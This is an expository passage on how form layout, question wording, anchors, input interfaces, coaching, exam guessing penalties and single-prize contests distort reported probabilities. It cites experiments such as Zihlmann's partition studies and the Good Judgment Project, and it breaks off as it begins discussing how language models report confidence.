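Keeping payoff figures off the screen removes one cause of distorted reports, but the layout of the answer form also affects the number people enter. In a Swiss laboratory experiment, people who were asked for the chance that they ranked first in a group of four said 38% on average. Others had to divide 100% among first, second, third and fourth place, and they gave first place 22%. The average chance of coming first in a group of four is 25%, so people looked overconfident only when the form asked about first place alone. Everyone faced the same payment rule, and nobody saw payoff figures.

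### How a form suggests an answer

Someone with no idea whether an event will happen can split 100% evenly between yes and no. With four categories, an even split puts 25% on each. Either split is a response default, an answer people can take from the form before thinking about the question. People who know something about the event move away from the default, but often not far enough.

Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, reports the ranking experiment and three others, and describes the answers with a mixture model:

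r = (1 − α) × p + α × d

The default, d, is an equal split over the categories shown, and α is the weight on it, between 0 and 1. If α is 0.25, a person who believes an event has a probability of 80% reports 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 50% = 72.5% on a yes-or-no form. If the event is one of four categories, its default is 25% and the same person reports 66.25%. Payment does little to prevent this shift toward the default, because the quadratic rule barely penalizes errors of this size.

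Nobody can observe p, but an experimenter can estimate α by giving two randomly chosen groups forms with different defaults. The groups should hold the same beliefs on average, so any difference in their average reports is α times the difference in the defaults. In the ranking experiment, the average reports differed by 16.1 points and the defaults by 25, so α is about 0.64.

An average weight of 0.64 could mean that everyone moved about two-thirds of the way to the default, or that about two-thirds of people entered the default and the rest reported their beliefs. In the second case, some of the individual reports would be undistorted.

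### Four experiments with two forms each

Zihlmann compared a form with a lower default and a form with a higher one in each of four settings.

| Event | People | Lower default | Average report | Higher default | Average report | Estimated α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The computer selected Urn A | 104 | 33% (three urns) | 46% | 50% (two urns) | 50% | 0.26 |
| Ranking first of four | 101 | 25% (four ranks) | 22% | 50% (first or not) | 38% | 0.64 |
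| A named team wins its match | 415 | 33% (win, draw, loss) | 38% | 50% (win or not) | 46% | 0.45 |
| Inflation between −2% and 2% | 2,477 | 20% (2 of 10 ranges) | 6% | 43% (6 of 14 ranges) | 9% | 0.13 |

In the urn task, a computer selected an urn, drew a ball from it and showed the color, and participants gave the chance that the ball came from Urn A. One version had two urns, and in the other Zihlmann split Urn B into two identical urns that shared its probability, so the correct answer for Urn A stayed the same. Each participant solved six problems in each version. Under the binarized rule, participants could win 8 Swiss francs, and they read only that their most accurate guess would earn the most.

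The ranking question followed in the same sessions. On both forms, only the probability of coming first counted for payment. Afterwards everyone named their most likely rank, and similar shares of both groups chose first place (17% and 15%). This suggests that the groups held similar beliefs and that the form changed only what they reported. But the sample is small, and the published effect size is compatible with an α anywhere from about 0.3 to nearly 1.

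The football bettors did not know they were in a study. They were taking part in a long-running Swiss prediction contest, which added a free game for the 2022 World Cup with prizes of up to 200 francs. For France against Denmark, one form listed "France wins or draw" and "Denmark wins", and the other listed the draw separately. The effect varied across the four matches. It was about 5 points for France against Denmark and 13 for Serbia against Switzerland, which implies values of α from roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

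Listing the draw separately may also have reminded some bettors that draws happen, in which case the form changed their beliefs as well as their reports. This is less likely in the urn experiment, because splitting Urn B gave people nothing new to consider.

The inflation answers came from a June 2022 survey by the German central bank, which did not pay respondents for accuracy. The weight on the default was lowest in this survey. Zihlmann suggests this is because inflation was then 7.9%, so a figure below 2% a year later seemed unlikely. The mixture model assumes the default has the same pull at every level of belief, and may fit poorly near 0% and 100%. Even so, the fourteen-range form raised the average report by about half. A central bank that changed its ranges between two surveys could easily mistake the effect for a change in public opinion. The US Federal Reserve, the European Central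 Bank and the Bank of England all use different ranges, which makes their results hard to compare.

These findings also show that hiding the payoffs has limited benefits. Zihlmann's participants saw no payoff figures and still put a weight of 0.26 on the default in the urn task, which is within the range for the Pittsburgh group that saw the full figures. Unlike the Pittsburgh students, they had to work out the answer themselves, and people who are unsure have more reason to rely on a default.

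### Partition dependence

Psychologists call this effect partition dependence, because the reported probability depends on how the possibilities are divided. The classic experiments changed only the wording of the question. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week. This wording suggests two possibilities, so the default is one-half. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, a wording that suggests seven possibilities and a default of one-seventh.

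The results combine this question with two similar ones, about a sports league and the stock market. When the wording suggested a longer list, 49% of answers equaled an even split over that list, compared with 19% under the yes-or-no wording. Only 94 people took part.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, applied the idea to professional risk analysis, where an analyst commonly lists a set of events and asks an expert for the probability of each. They found that the answers were biased toward an equal split over whichever events the analyst had listed, and attributed this to people starting with equal probabilities and adjusting them too little. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, expressed the reported probability as a weighted sum of the support for an event and an equal-split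 term, which is close to Zihlmann's formula.

*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025), a larger replication with 603 Americans, found mostly the same effects, but weaker. The table gives the median answers.

| Event | Median, yes-or-no wording (default 50%) | Median, list wording | Default with list wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 24% | 15% | 14% |
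| Michigan wins the scoring title in a seven-team league | 20% | 15% | 14% |
| IBM's stock rises most of 30 | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| A job applicant gets one of 10 offers made to 100 people | 70% | 50% | 10% |

The difference for IBM could have been due to chance. For the weekday question, the list wording has the higher default and produced the higher answers, so list wording doesn't simply make people report lower numbers. Many people also ignored the suggestion when asked about Sunday. A third of those who read the yes-or-no wording still gave an answer within five points of one-seventh, presumably because they had counted the days themselves. Categories printed on a form may be harder to ignore than categories implied by a sentence, though neither study compared the two.

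Whether wording affects decisions is less clear. Fox and Rottenstreich offered people a choice between $10 for certain and $50 if a particular stock rose more than the 29 others in its index. With the yes-or-no wording, 23% took the bet, compared with 11% with the list wording. Ding and Feldman's replication found no such difference (21% and 24%). This could mean that wording changes the probabilities people report but not the choices they make. But the replication did not pay anyone according to their choice, and it used the IBM question, for which the reported probabilities had also barely differed between the two wordings.

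Trading for money does not remove partition dependence. Sonnemann, Camerer, Fox and Langer had 192 people trade bets on financial, sports and weather events, according to The Journalist's Resource. They divided the possible values of each event into four intervals, then merged the two lowest for one group of traders and the two highest for another, and still found partition dependence. Asking for a range doesn't remove it either. In two experiments in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people gave a lower and an upper probability for each event, and their answers still depended on the categories.

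### When 50% means "I don't know"

A respondent who writes 50% may think the evidence is evenly balanced, or may have no evidence. Answers of the second kind distort the average. Suppose three-quarters of respondents believe an event has a 10% chance, and the rest have no idea. If the rest enter 50% on a yes-or-no form, the average report is 20%. If the form instead lists the event as one of four categories and they enter 25%, the average is just under 14%.

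When people in the replication were asked about the hottest day, 19% of those who saw the yes-or-no wording gave an answer within five points of 50%, compared with 11% of those who saw the list wording. The weather was the same for both groups, so a good part of the first group's answers near 50% came from the wording.

Economists have tried to separate the two meanings with a second question. After someone has reported, say, 70%, the experimenter asks how certain they are that the correct probability lies between 69% and 71%. Enke and Graeber call a lack of this certainty cognitive uncertainty, and in 2023 they linked it to compressed reports. Zihlmann asked the same question after each urn problem and also found that less certain participants gave answers closer to the default, and that their answers changed less when the correct probability changed. Participants were no less certain with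 three urns than with two, so splitting Urn B moved the default without making the problem seem harder.

A person who doesn't trust their own arithmetic has a good reason to avoid an extreme answer. If a rough calculation gives 95%, and such calculations often go wrong, a report of 85% may be more accurate. But people move toward a number that depends on how many categories the form lists. The evidence on cognitive uncertainty is also correlational. Researchers didn't assign people to be uncertain, and the people who felt uncertain may have differed in other ways, such as their skill with probabilities.

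### Numbers shown before the question

A form can also influence answers by showing a number, which psychologists call an anchor, before the question. Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring and subjective belief distributions*, tested anchors in two online experiments with 1,467 people in total. In the first, 732 participants answered questions about the price of hotel rooms in Rome. Some first had to say whether the average price was above or below $134, and others whether it was above or below $546. They then either estimated the average price or spread their answer over a range of prices.

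People gave higher estimates after seeing the high anchor than after seeing the low one, and the gap was 2.4 times as large when they gave a single average as when they gave a whole distribution. Distributions from people who saw either anchor were also narrower than those from people who saw none, and tended to lean toward the anchor. An irrelevant number can therefore make people appear more certain, whereas an equal-split default makes them appear less certain.

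Holm and colleagues list several explanations for anchoring. People may start from the anchor and adjust too little, or the anchor may bring to mind facts that fit it. They may also take the anchor as a hint from the experimenter, in which case the belief itself has changed, for a fairly sensible reason. The experiments used prices, not probabilities. A sample answer in the instructions, such as "for example, 70%", might have a similar effect, but that is an inference from the hotel study.

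### A flat distribution reported with a peak

If someone believes that all the categories are equally likely, their belief matches the default, so the mixture model predicts that they will report an equal split whatever the value of α. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) found in *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation* that most people report something else.

In one experiment, 379 people in Germany bid in an auction against a computer that chose its bid at random, with every number in a range equally likely. Participants had to answer questions about these probabilities correctly before they could continue. They then divided 100% among five equal parts of the range to show how likely the computer's bid was to fall in each. The correct answer was 20% for each part, but 73% of participants gave a different answer, and 54% reported a single peak away from the two ends. On average,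 the five parts received 14%, 23%, 28%, 21% and 14%.

Misunderstanding explains little of this. Among people who got the easiest practice question right at the first attempt, 52% still reported a peak, compared with 61% of those who got it wrong. Risk aversion can't explain it either, because the quadratic rule gives a risk-averse person who believes in an equal split no reason to report anything else. Few people used the report to insure themselves against losing the auction, since only 13 of the 379 gave answers that fit such a plan.

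With an odd number of categories, the middle one may have attracted attention. But Crosetto and colleagues point to another experiment with 20 categories, in which the average answers also peaked near the center. People who expected higher bids from the computer bid more themselves, so at least some seem to have believed the distributions they reported.

When the categories are steps along a numerical range, as in an inflation survey, some people may be drawn toward the middle of the range rather than toward an equal split. The mixture model with an equal-split default would then give a wrong estimate of how far their reports are from their beliefs.

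### Typing, sliding and drawing

How people enter an answer matters most when there are many numbers to enter. In *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, Crosetto and De Haan (2022) asked 372 online workers to copy a distribution shown on the screen, so the correct answer was always visible. One group typed a number for each category, and another moved a slider for each. A third group drew a curve by clicking and dragging points. The fourth started with a bell curve, similar to the one on Metaculus, and adjusted it with three handles. Each person completed 24 screens, with 45 or 15 seconds for each.

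The average accuracy scores, where 100 is a perfect copy, were as follows.

| Number of categories | Drawing | Sliders | Typing | Preset curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 68.5 | 70.5 | 64.5 | 48.3 |
| 15 | 61.6 | 52.3 | 43.3 | 46.5 |
| 30 | 51.8 | 25.7 | 20.0 | 47.5 |

Typing, sliders and drawing worked about equally well with seven categories, but typing and sliders failed badly with thirty, largely because people ran out of time or gave up. Crosetto and De Haan designed the drawing tool themselves, and the tight time limits favored fast methods. A forecaster with ten minutes could probably type thirty numbers accurately.

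Many people left the preset curve almost as they found it. On average, its users made little or no improvement on 11 of the 24 screens, compared with 4 for typing, 1.5 for sliders and 1 for drawing. The comparison is a little unfair, because the preset curve already earned some money without any work and could not reproduce a shape with two peaks. But it illustrates the risk that a starting value will be recorded as someone's answer whether they agree with it or just didn't bother to change it.

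The same participants also forecast the highest temperature in New York on July 4, on a scale from 60°F to 120°F. The average forecast was 89.7°F with the preset curve and between 85.0°F and 87.7°F with the other tools. The symmetric preset curve was presumably centered at first on 90°F, the middle of the scale. It seems to have pulled forecasts toward that starting value, but individual answers varied so much that the differences between the tools were not statistically significant.

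None of these experiments changed only the starting value. The preset curve also differed from the other tools in its handles and its range of possible shapes, and Crosetto and De Haan leave the effect of different starting distributions to future research. The Pittsburgh experiments used the same slider for every group, so they can't show the effect of its starting value either. There is good reason to be wary of a slider that starts at 50%, but these studies can't show how many points it moves the average answer.

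Holm and colleagues found that inattentive people produced distributions with sharp spikes when typing numbers into many categories and flat ones when drawing. An analyst could mistake the spikes for strong opinions and the flat curves for real uncertainty. In the published version of the copying study, *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, drawn distributions were smoother and had fewer stray spikes, but smoothness doesn't necessarily mean that people thought more carefully about their answers.

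### Choosing a form

The number of categories has the best-documented effect, and it matters most for rare events. Suppose the weight on the default is 0.26, as in the urn experiment, and a respondent believes an event has a 2% chance. The mixture model predicts a report of 14.5% on a yes-or-no form and about 4% on a form where the event is one of ten categories. The real gap may be smaller, since the model is least reliable for such extreme probabilities.

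Adding categories can also make the distortion worse. A safety team might list nine ways a system could fail, followed by "no failure". An equal split over these ten categories gives failure a probability of 90%. With the same weight of 0.26 on the equal split, someone who believes the chance of failure is 10% would report about 31%, compared with about 20% on a yes-or-no form. If the decision depends only on whether the system fails, the team should ask that question separately and use the list to find out how it might fail.

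The number of categories always affects the answers. A default value does no harm if it equals the respondent's belief, but the designer doesn't know that belief in advance. The practical rule is to choose categories that match the decision, use the same ones for every group and every year, and publish them with the results. This prevents a change of form from looking like a change of opinion, although reported differences will still be smaller than the real ones. Giving two forms to randomly chosen halves of the sample lets the designer estimate how much the form shifts answers and correct for it, but this requires a larger sample and a more complicated analysis.

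Blank fields are safer than preset ones. A slider can start without a handle, which appears only when the respondent clicks on the scale. Zihlmann used a slider with no starting position for the question about certainty. But some people will skip a blank question or take longer over it. In the copying study, the preset curve worked better than the drawing tool only when people had 15 seconds to copy an irregular shape. A designer who needs a preset value for speed should at least vary that value at random between respondents and record whether each respondent moved it.

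An "I don't know" box means that fewer uninformed people answer 50%. The German central bank's survey accepted "I don't know" answers, and Zihlmann left them out of the analysis. But the people who tick the box probably differ from those who don't, so the remaining sample may no longer represent the public. A follow-up question about certainty keeps everyone in the sample, but it takes more of their time, and the answers are hard to reward because there is often no way to check them.

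For a single probability, a text box is simple and has no starting value. For up to about seven categories, typing and sliders are both adequate, and drawing the distribution becomes worthwhile at around fifteen. Respondents can also set the range themselves. In *Direct Elicitation of Parametric Belief Distributions*, Americans first entered the lowest and highest inflation they thought possible, then used two sliders to set the average and the spread. This avoids a fixed list of categories, but it can't record a belief with two peaks.

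Forms with several categories also need a rule for answers that don't add up to 100%. Software can rescale them automatically, which saves effort but may turn a typing mistake into a plausible answer. Bettors in the World Cup contest had to do the addition themselves, and Zihlmann had to exclude four people whose probabilities for at least one match came to more than 100%. A running total beside the boxes would probably have helped them notice those errors before submitting.

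## Coaching people and setting exam or contest rules

Even a well-designed form can't correct people's habits, so anyone who needs honest probabilities may also want to coach the people who give them, though coaching can overcorrect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, gave 500 general-knowledge questions to eight people who had studied overconfidence, including themselves. They got 75% of the answers right but gave themselves, on average, only a 68% chance of being right, and every one of them was underconfident. Twelve people with no training were overconfident on average, with 68% right and an average confidence of 74%.

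Organizers of exams and forecasting contests also coach participants, intentionally or not. Telling participants not to guess, or giving a prize only to the winner, can change their answers even when their knowledge stays the same.

### Telling an improvement from a shift

Suppose half the questions in a quiz are easy and half are hard. A contestant gets 90% of the easy questions right with an average stated confidence of 85%, and 60% of the hard ones right with an average stated confidence of 75%. Overall, the contestant is overconfident by 5 points. One coach tells the contestant to subtract five points from every stated confidence. Another teaches the contestant to notice which questions are hard.

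| | Confidence on easy questions (90% right) | Confidence on hard questions (60% right) | Overall overconfidence | Sensitivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before coaching | 85% | 75% | +5 points | 0.33 |
| After taking five points off everything | 80% | 70% | 0 | 0.33 |
| After learning to spot hard questions | 90% | 60% | 0 | 1 |

The last column is a measure that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff used. It divides the difference in confidence between easy and hard questions by the difference in the share of right answers. Before coaching, this is (85 − 75) / (90 − 60) = 0.33. Subtracting the same amount from every stated confidence changes neither difference, so the ratio stays at 0.33.

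A changed response habit therefore moves confidence by about the same amount on every kind of question. The contestant's overall figure now looks perfect, but their confidence is still 10 points too low on easy questions and 10 points too high on hard ones, gaps that better calibration would close. On a quiz with only easy questions, the first coach's advice would have doubled the error.

Better knowledge produces more right answers or better resolution, meaning forecasts that distinguish events that happen from events that don't. Moving every forecast by five points changes neither the number of right answers nor the resolution.

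### Feedback and explanation

Feedback can quickly improve people's calibration. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Training for calibration* (1980), people rated their confidence on 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after each one. Their calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. In Benson and Önkal's *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions, and feedback on calibration made them better calibrated.

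Explaining calibration to people did not, alone, measurably reduce their overconfidence. For *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981) gave 71 people 200 questions. About half of them read the usual short instructions. The others read three typed pages that compared a calibrated person to a calibrated thermometer and worked through the results of two imaginary respondents. Average overconfidence was between 8 and 12 points for men and for women in both groups, and 66 of the 71 people were overconfident.

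Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had suggested that people can sense fairly well which of their answers are right, but turn that sense into the wrong number. This may explain why one round of feedback succeeded where three pages of explanation failed. Someone may understand what 90% means and still not know how often they are right when they feel 90% sure. They can learn that from a table of their own results but not from a general explanation.

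Lichtenstein and Fischhoff favored a different account, that overconfidence comes mainly from how people think about the question. They pointed out that Koriat and colleagues had reduced overconfidence without explaining the scale further, by asking people to list one or more reasons their chosen answer might be wrong. The two accounts are compatible, since some of the error may come from the judgment and some from translating it into a number.

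Warnings have often failed to reduce overconfidence. *A Little Learning* (Fischhoff and Slovic, 1978) reports eight experiments in which people were almost uniformly overconfident, even after a warning that the tasks were difficult.

### Experts who overcorrected

The test that made the experts look underconfident also included 15 people who had taken the calibration training three months to a year earlier.

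| Group | Right answers | Overconfidence | Mean squared calibration error | Sensitivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 untrained people | 68% | +5.7 points | 0.0118 | 0.37 |
| 15 trained people | 67% | −2.9 points | 0.0055 | 0.30 |
| 8 experts | 75% | −6.8 points | 0.0100 | 0.60 |

The experts were underconfident, and their calibration was no better than that of people who had never heard of the subject. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that the experts were so determined not to be overconfident that they overcorrected. This is an inference, because nobody had tested these eight before they began studying calibration. It rests on an older test of 19 similar researchers and staff, who knew nothing about calibration and were severely overconfident. The experts also adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of a question better than either of the other groups did, though they may have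 had this skill before they studied calibration.

The trained group had the best calibration score but no better sensitivity than the untrained group, which is the pattern expected if training changed a habit. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff acknowledged that the trained people may have been lucky with the test's difficulty. They estimated that this group would be best calibrated on a test where it got 63% right, and it got 67% right on the actual test. An easier test would have made the same people look too cautious.

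A coach who tells people to be humble, or a developer who puts that instruction in a language model's prompt, could cause the same uniform shift, though these experiments tested only people.

### A short course for forecasters

The best evidence that coaching can improve answers as well as shift them comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began sponsoring in 2011. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how one team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to different kinds of training. In the first year, 1,593 people answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Some had no training. Others took a probability course of about 45 minutes, which taught them to look up how often similar events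 had happened, average estimates from several sources and watch for overconfidence. A third group learned to imagine alternative scenarios, which helped somewhat less than the probability course.

The table gives average scores on Brier's original scale of 0 to 2, where lower is better.

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, working alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
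| Year 1, working alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 2, working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, working alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Year 2, in teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, in teams, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

The gains were modest but fairly consistent for people working alone, and they lasted through each tournament season of eight to ten months, during which forecasters could reread the material whenever they liked. The project ran for two more years, making four in total, and each year trained forecasters scored between 6% and 12% better than untrained ones after a course that took about an hour at most. Training helped teams less consistently, and in the second year trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week of a question.

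Training improved calibration, but the effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04 in the first year and slightly under 0.05 in the second). The evidence for better resolution was much stronger (p < 0.001 in both years). Moving every forecast toward 50% can't improve resolution, so the course must have changed what people believed as well as how they reported it. This makes sense, since much of the course taught them where to find evidence.

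It did not eliminate overconfidence. Across the tournament, forecasts of 100% made early in a question's life were right only about 70% of the time. Every group saw a leaderboard, and the top 2% of forecasters earned the title of "superforecaster", so the ranking may have encouraged some of those forecasts. We can't tell whether it did, because the experiment had no group without a leaderboard.

Good coaching can also look bad on a single question. In one case, forecasters estimated the chance that a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. Then, in December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

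Shorter courses also seem to help a little. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more demanding version of their training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration. They found this by statistically matching similar students, which gives weaker evidence than the tournament's large randomized groups.

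### Penalties for guessing in exams

Exams are where most people first meet a scoring rule. On a multiple-choice question with k options, a candidate who knows nothing has a 1/k chance of a mark. To cancel this advantage, many exams use formula scoring, which deducts part of a mark for each wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and a blank earns 0, a blind guess is worth on average

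1/k − λ(k − 1)/k,

which is zero when λ = 1/(k − 1). With five options, the penalty is a quarter of a mark.

Most candidates know something, however. If the option that looks best has probability p of being right, choosing it is worth

p − (1 − p)/(k − 1) = (kp − 1)/(k − 1),

which is positive whenever p is above 1/k. The best-looking of k options can't have a probability below 1/k, so answering never loses marks on average. In the terms used earlier for abstention, this penalty sets the confidence threshold exactly at chance. The next table shows what a guess is worth with five options.

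| Wrong options ruled out | Chance of guessing right | Average marks gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.38 |

The proper instruction follows from this arithmetic. According to Frary, in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, examiners tell candidates who are unsure to guess if they can rule out at least one option, and otherwise to leave the question blank. Candidates who ignore this and guess blindly lose nothing on average.

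"Do not guess" is a different instruction, and candidates who follow it score lower on average. Suppose a candidate can rule out two of the five options on each of 20 questions but isn't sure of any answer. Leaving all 20 blank loses an average of 3.3 marks compared with guessing among the remaining options. A candidate with the same knowledge who answers all 20 has only about a 6% chance of scoring lower than the one who leaves them blank. The exam then ranks the two differently although they know the same things.

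Andra and Magnano (2011) report that Budescu and Bar-Hillel argued in 1993 that guessing is bad for people who make tests but not necessarily for those who take them. Lucky guesses add noise to the scores, which is the test maker's problem, but candidates who heed a warning against guessing may give up marks to reduce it. Andra and Magnano also describe a comparison in which formula scoring did not make scores more stable and made a test of mathematical reasoning less valid. The penalized scores partly measured a trait that had little to do with the subject, plausibly willingness to take risks.

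Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali (2005), in *Scoring and keying multiple choice tests*, call penalties for wrong answers "irrational" and prefer to count right answers only. They suggest that penalties survive because test makers, candidates and coaches share mistaken intuitions. With no penalty, the correct advice is to answer every question. This puts cautious and bold candidates on the same footing, but it also removes any reason to admit ignorance. A language-model benchmark that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else has the same effect. Counting only right answers is acceptable if an examiner just wants to rank candidates, but not if the examiner wants to know how sure they are.

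### Who leaves questions blank

In *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, Coffman and Klinowski (2020) compared results from Chile's national university entrance exam before and after Chile removed the penalty. Women had skipped many more questions than men, and the change reduced this difference. It also narrowed the gender gap in scores, mainly among high-performing candidates and in mathematics, social science and chemistry.

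A before-and-after comparison can reflect other changes between years. Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2021), in *Brave boys and play-it-safe girls*, avoided this problem by comparing the same students under two rules. In about 10,000 mathematics tests, a blank answer earned marks on half of the questions and scored the same as a wrong answer on the other half. Girls left more questions blank than boys did when blanks earned marks.

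The pattern varies between exams. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* found that, in Turkey's college admissions test, women skipped more questions than men in the quantitative track but not measurably more in the others. Among quantitative students, the gap was larger in mathematics and reversed in literature. Women in Academia Report's *Research Examines How Men and Women Differ in Answering Multiple-Choice Test Questions* describes another exam, which reduced the number of options per question in 2015. Candidates answered nine more questions on average than the year before. Women skipped more than men in the upper half of the results but less in the bottom fifth. In a microeconomics exam at a Spanish university, where the questions that carried penalties were varied at random, women outscored men by more on the part with penalties than on the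 part without. So a penalty doesn't always hurt women, but it makes a score depend partly on how a candidate feels about risk.

Describing the penalty differently can also change how willing people are to guess. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* found that the framing of the scoring rule had this effect in three experiments, which asked people how certain they would need to be before answering questions on hypothetical tests.

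Some exams let candidates show partial knowledge directly, so they don't have to choose between guessing and leaving a blank. In elimination testing, candidates mark the options they believe are wrong. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* reports that, compared with ordinary penalties, this method reduced the share of students who left at least one question blank by 28.3% on average but did not raise the average grade. Candidates can also spread their answer over several options according to how sure they are. Petrova (2026), in *Women score higher than men on fluid intelligence tests*, reports an experiment where women outscored men on an intelligence test when they could do this and had money at stake. An exam that accepts only one answer may therefore miss some of what candidates know about their own uncertainty.

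### Contests with a single prize

A forecasting contest can use a proper scoring rule and still reward dishonest reports. Suppose two people forecast one event under the quadratic rule, and the higher score wins the only prize. One believes the event has an 80% chance and knows that the other will report 90%. By her own estimate, she has a 20% chance of winning if she reports 80%, but an 80% chance if she reports 95%. This example adapts one from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021).

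| Report | Wins the prize if the event | Chance of winning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | does not happen | 20% | 0.84 |
| 95% | happens | 80% | 0.82 |
| 100% | happens | 80% | 0.80 |

Exaggerating to 95% lowers the forecaster's expected score by about 0.02 points and quadruples the chance of winning. The rival can reason the same way, which makes both reports more extreme. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) showed in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate toward 0% or 100%.

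People do this in practice. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on Kaggle, a data science competition website. The winner modeled both the games and the other competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, warned that prizes for the top few places in Metaculus tournaments encouraged forecasters to distort their probabilities and discouraged them from sharing information.

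Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a clear leader can gain by hedging, even in a contest with many questions, where many organizers assume honesty will be rewarded. In a contest on ten independent events, for example, each event might have a favored outcome with a 90% chance. One forecaster knows this, and the only rival knows nothing and reports 50% every time. If the leader reports 90% throughout, the favored outcome must occur more than seven times to guarantee a win. If the leader reports 70%, more than six is enough. Counting ties as a coin toss, the leader's chance of winning is about 96% with honest reports and 99% with hedged ones.

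The proof holds for larger contests too, but the incentive to misreport may be tiny. With 32 such events, the honest leader wins more than 99.9% of the time. Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants will be roughly truthful if each thinks they might win and is unsure enough about the other's reports and the outcomes. When people near the bottom of a leaderboard give extreme forecasts and a leader who is far ahead gives cautious ones, an analyst should consider the prize as a possible cause before blaming anyone's calibration.

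Paying every forecaster in proportion to their score removes the problem, but a single large prize attracts more publicity and is easier to administer. Witkowski and colleagues keep the single prize and use the scores as lottery odds. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each one's chance of winning is

(1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others).

Forecasters can't control each other's scores, so the only way for them to raise this chance is to raise their own expected score. In the two-person example, a forecaster now has a 50.5% chance of winning the prize by reporting honestly and a 49.4% chance by exaggerating to 95%. The drawback is that with one event, the prize is almost a coin toss. With many independent events, the organizer can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then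 approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

### What a coach should say

A coach should start with the person's own record. Feedback such as "Of the answers you rated 90%, 75% were right" shows a specific error to correct, and a single session of about 200 questions is enough to produce such figures. The coach should report these figures separately for easy and hard questions, because many people are too cautious on easy questions and too bold on hard ones. "You are overconfident" and "be more humble" are poor advice because people can follow them by lowering every probability, including those that were already too low.

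Asking how often events like this happen and what could make this answer wrong is more useful than giving a general warning. Both questions direct attention to the evidence instead of the number. If someone is already underconfident, though, the coach should ask for reasons on both sides. The coach also doesn't need to go through the payoffs for each possible report, since giving people the full figures made misreporting much more common in Pittsburgh.

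Before an exam, candidates should know the actual penalty for a wrong answer and how it affects when to answer. With the usual penalty, they should answer whenever they can rule out even one option, and they needn't worry about guessing blindly. If the penalty is larger, the confidence needed to justify answering rises above chance, so the advice has to change.

In a contest with one prize, a coach can't truthfully tell people that reporting their real beliefs gives them the best chance of winning. Organizers who want honest forecasts have to change how they award the prize before they tell contestants that honest reporting is the best strategy.

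## Wording the confidence question for a language model

Someone using a trained language model can usually change only the text it reads, but small changes to that text can have large effects on the confidence it reports. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sets of ten graduate-level chemistry questions. When the model answered the questions and also estimated how many it had got right, its estimates averaged 69%. When it only estimated how many it could answer, they averaged 51%. It got 38% or 39% of the questions right either way.

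### Four measures of confidence

Asking for a number is only one way to measure a model's confidence. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculate a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can combine the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, usually as a geometric mean:

token confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

An answer with two tokens, one with a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.4, has a token confidence of √0.36 = 0.6.

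| Measure | Example | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | "Confidence: 85%" | The model's written estimate that its answer is right |
| Verbal category or hedge | "Highly likely" | The same, once someone has assigned a number to the words |
| Token probability | 0.6 | How likely the model was to write exactly those tokens at that point |
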